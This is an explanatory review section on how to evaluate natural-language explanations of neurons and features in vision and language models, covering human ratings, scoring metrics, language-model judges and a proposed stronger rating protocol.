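The best-known early study of human descriptions is *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), by Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues. They showed people only the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked for one sentence summarizing everything in those regions. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models.

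The researchers used these sentences to train MILAN, a system that describes new units. For a set of images E, it looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term favours sentences that people would write about these images. The second, with λ set to 0.2, penalizes sentences that people would write about almost any unit. It discourages labels such as "object" only because they are common. Neither term uses images that do not activate the unit.

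The researchers compared MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. On four networks left out of its training, MILAN scored 0.31–0.38, while an older method that picks one word from a list scored 0.21–0.25. Different people's descriptions of the same unit scored only 0.17–0.27 when compared with each other. MILAN may have scored higher than people did because it learned the most typical human phrasing, though the two ranges may not be strictly comparable.

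For one unit, the three people apparently wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be reasonable summaries of the same 15 images, but they make very different predictions about the other images in the collection, so agreement with human descriptions is an easy standard to meet. Hernandez and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check rather than direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

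Their editing experiment is better evidence. They trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the name of their class printed in the corner, and tested it on pictures with random class names printed there. The printed names misled the classifier, and it scored 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Switching off 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while using the same ranking to choose from all units raised it by less than one point. So the descriptions that mentioned text helped identify units that affected the classifier in the way those descriptions suggest. The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide how many units to switch off, but accuracy still rose by 3.1 points when they decided without them.

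### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores instead of the labels. They began with units whose best or correct label they knew, along with the list of inputs that the label covers. In one check, they randomly removed half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A good score should fall both times. These are the shares of units for which it did, averaged over several vision and language models:

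| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation over half top, half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

When people rate top images, they measure the score in the first row, which never fell when the label became too broad. In the dog example, adding 1,000 random images to the 1,000 with dogs would even raise this score from 90% to about 91%, because a few of the 20 active images without dogs would now count as fitting.

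The last row matters because well-known versions of the prediction design mix top inputs with random ones. This mix contains far more inputs that activate the unit than a normal sample would, so the score is closer to a rating of top images.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, and five passed both checks. Those five include ordinary correlation and F1, which is high only when recall and precision are both high. For the dog unit, F1 is 0.30 and the correlation is 0.38, with the unit counted as either on or off. A researcher who saw either score would have reason to be wary of the 90%.

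Passing the checks doesn't protect against surface correlations, because the checks added and removed inputs at random. In the fruit example, the label "ripe" for the redness unit has 90% recall and precision, so its F1 is 0.9 even though the label is wrong.

### People judge the pictures, not the unit

A follow-up study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used the better score. Raters saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations.

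Having three people check every image for one label would have cost about $600. Instead, the researchers used the neuron's activity and estimates from SigLIP to favour images whose answers were likely to affect the correlation most. They then weighted the results to correct for this selection. With 90 images and two raters, checking one label cost $0.72, and checking 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $720.

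Individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If raters made errors at this rate on the 10,000 images in the dog example, they would correctly mark 870 dogs and also mark 1,170 images without one. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine answers. If 1% of images show a concept and two raters both say that it is present, the probability that they are right is

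0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

So two votes in favour are still not enough. The formula also assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which would be false if both mistook the same wolf for a dog.

The best of the five labelling methods reached an average correlation of 0.19, and the others reached 0.12–0.16. The flawed label "dog" would score about twice as high as the best method's average. The comparison is rough, because the methods' correlations used the full range of activations and were probably lowered by rater errors. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a one-concept label can't describe them well.

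The two methods that used large language models to write labels scored about 0.12, no better than most of the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is partly because these two methods describe only the strongest activations. The winning method learned its labels from SigLIP, which also helped select the images and, in one analysis, supplied the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule. It still came first when every image had the same starting probability, so its lead was probably not just due to reusing SigLIP.

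### Testing neuron explanations by firing and by intervention

Even under the prediction design, a poor explanation can score very high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each one by using it to predict the neuron's activations. The study sampled 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6%.

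The researchers first tested when the neurons fired. They used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words or phrases. They also searched a large text corpus for words that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether those words fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

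Only 64% of the words that fit the explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated it fit the explanation. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. So the explanations contained real information but were far from reliable. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, even though weak activations may have little effect on the model.

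Huang and colleagues also describe how such an explanation can score so well. GPT-4's score used ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

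In the second test, Huang and colleagues changed the neurons' activity. The model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer no more often than neurons chosen at random. Explanations about numbers worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked far better than either method. Influential neurons therefore evidently existed, and the explanations were a bad way to find them, so the tasks can't be entirely to blame for the poor result. However, the researchers never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself. Part of the problem may be that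 these concepts are spread over many neurons, so that no explanation of one neuron could pass this test.

### When a language model does the rating

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. The usual measure is how often they agree, which can be misleading. If two raters each accept 90% of descriptions at random, they will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

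κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two raters would have a kappa of zero. If they agreed 91% of the time, it would be 0.5. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, included a random rater as a check. The random rater's kappa with human experts was about zero, compared with 0.65 for the model judge and 0.70 between the experts.

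In *C2R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used descriptions to predict whether features would activate. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting description scores correlated at only 0.74. If most of the predictions were easy, the few disagreements may have fallen on the cases that separate good descriptions from bad ones.

Agreement between people and model judges also depends on the question. For explanations of how parts of a model work together, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for the quality of descriptions and 0.48 for whether a plan to test the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on the second question. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that model judges were more lenient than people when rating explanations of software failures.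 The judges passed about 90% of explanations for brevity, while people passed 58%. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing model judges with human ratings of captions. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare two methods but not to report what share of descriptions is accurate.

The most relevant study is *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose system explains a feature by connecting the inputs that activate it with the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Two interpretability researchers independently rated 40 of these explanations. The model judge's pass-or-fail decisions matched one researcher's in 95.0% of cases and the other's in 92.5%. The researchers agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases (kappa 0.83), but in only 70% (kappa 0.58) when they had to say how a feature's inputs and outputs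 were related.

The agreement is strong, but the raters scored what the study itself calls plausibility. The raters and the judge had evidence about the feature's behaviour, so they were in a much better position to assess an explanation than someone who sees only a photograph. Still, their agreement shows that the judge can replace these raters, which doesn't establish that the explanations are true of the features. Krojer and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with their own ratings has the same limit.

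The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a test in which a model reads an explanation and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the explanation describes the marked words. In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, examples that did not activate a feature had 3.6 marks on average, while examples that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks scored 0.969 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The language models that read the explanation scored 0.838.

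Chen gave the rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks on the non-activating examples, but a similar rule without that information still scored about 0.90. The clue makes a high score on this test weak evidence for an explanation. It doesn't prove that earlier comparisons between features were wrong, because the language models don't seem to have used it. One of them scored almost the same in a rerun after Chen removed the clue.

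Chen's better test swaps explanations between features. On text cut at random points, a commercial model's predictions correlated with a feature's real activations at 0.331 when given the right explanation and at 0.013 when given another feature's. The difference must come from what the explanations contain.

### What people are good at judging

How people use a word determines what it covers, so no measurement of a network could settle whether "dog" includes a toy dog or a wolf cross. A label is useful only if it means what its readers take it to mean. A method that used "dog" in a sense its readers don't share would fail at labelling, even if it scored well.

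People can also notice when a label is too vague to test. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in the OpenAI project contained the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". Two raters could disagree about whether such a label is accurate even if they agree on what the pictures show and how the neuron responds.

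Ratings of top images also catch gross errors cheaply. At the price Oikarinen and colleagues paid, one person can check 15 images for six cents. MILAN described one unit as "noodle dishes", but a person who looked at the unit's images had described animals, food, instruments and other objects. If most of a unit's top images don't fit the label, the label is almost certainly wrong or badly incomplete. A poor rating is therefore much stronger evidence against a label than a good rating is for it.

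This holds only when the raters know the subject. Crowd workers can recognize a lizard, but it takes dermatologists to judge labels for the units of a skin-cancer classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd ratings may favour simple descriptions over more complex ones that require expert knowledge.

### A stronger protocol

A better study can keep the rater's task just as simple. Raters see one image and one label and say whether the label applies, without knowing whether the unit fired or which method produced the label. The study also needs four additions, each of which reveals an error that top images don't reveal.

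*Images that don't activate the unit* reveal labels that are too broad. Suppose a researcher shows raters 100 images that activate the dog unit and 100 random ones that don't. The raters would find dogs in about 90 of the first group and 8 of the second. In this sample, the unit activated for 90 of 98 dog images, or 92%. But each image in the first group represents two in the full collection, and each image in the second represents 98. Weighting the images by these numbers gives an estimate close to the true 18%. Since that estimate depends on about eight dog images that didn't activate the unit, a real study would need a larger second group.

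*Near-miss images* show when a label is too narrow or names something that merely accompanies the concept. For a unit labelled "dog", useful near misses include wolves, cats on leads, empty kennels and dogs in unlikely places. If the unit fires for wolves, "dog" is too narrow. If it fires for leads and kennels without dogs, the label names the wrong part of the scene. Random images that don't activate the unit are mostly of streets and kitchens, so they would not distinguish a dog unit from a unit for four-legged animals.

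Liu and colleagues automated this step for text by having a language model write prompts just outside a label's meaning. Across 250 features, the features did not activate on 80% of these prompts with the first labels and on 93% after the system revised the labels. However, the system used this kind of test to make its revisions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of near misses. Someone also still has to think of the right confusion to test for. For example, a set of wolves and foxes would not reveal that a unit responds to dog leads.

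Researchers can also generate the test images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in monkeys' visual areas from images that activate them either strongly or weakly. It then generates new images from each description and tests them on computer models of the neurons. The generated images also need to include near misses, which fall just outside the description. If a unit fires for all dogs, images generated from the label "poodle" will activate it, and the label will seem correct even though it is too narrow.

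A *blind control* helps detect labels that come from the describing model's expectations. It replaces a unit's top images with random ones from the same collection. If raters accept the blind descriptions almost as often as the real ones, their acceptance is little evidence that the real descriptions reflect anything in the network. A description may still be true even if the blind control also produces it.

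Researchers can catch vague labels and lenient raters by giving raters a label from another unit and measuring how often they accept it. Raters would accept "outdoor scene" for almost any unit. *Social Caption* (2026) used a similar check on model judges, pairing videos with unrelated descriptions to see whether the judges gave scores indiscriminately. Some swapped labels should come from similar units, because if raters prefer "dog" to a label for teapots, that shows only that "dog" is in roughly the right category. Swapping can't show that every detail is true, since a verbalizer's description can identify the right activation even when most of its claims are false.

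All four additions test only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output. Liu and colleagues describe a feature that activates for cats and makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features whose inputs and outputs they could both describe reliably, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. A label meant to predict the effect of switching off a unit therefore also needs to be tested with an intervention, like those Huang and colleagues carried out.

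The extra ratings are affordable. With 300 images, two raters and three labels (the real one, a blind one and a swapped one), each unit needs 1,800 answers. At the crowd-sourced study's price of $0.004 per answer, 1,800 answers cost $7.20.
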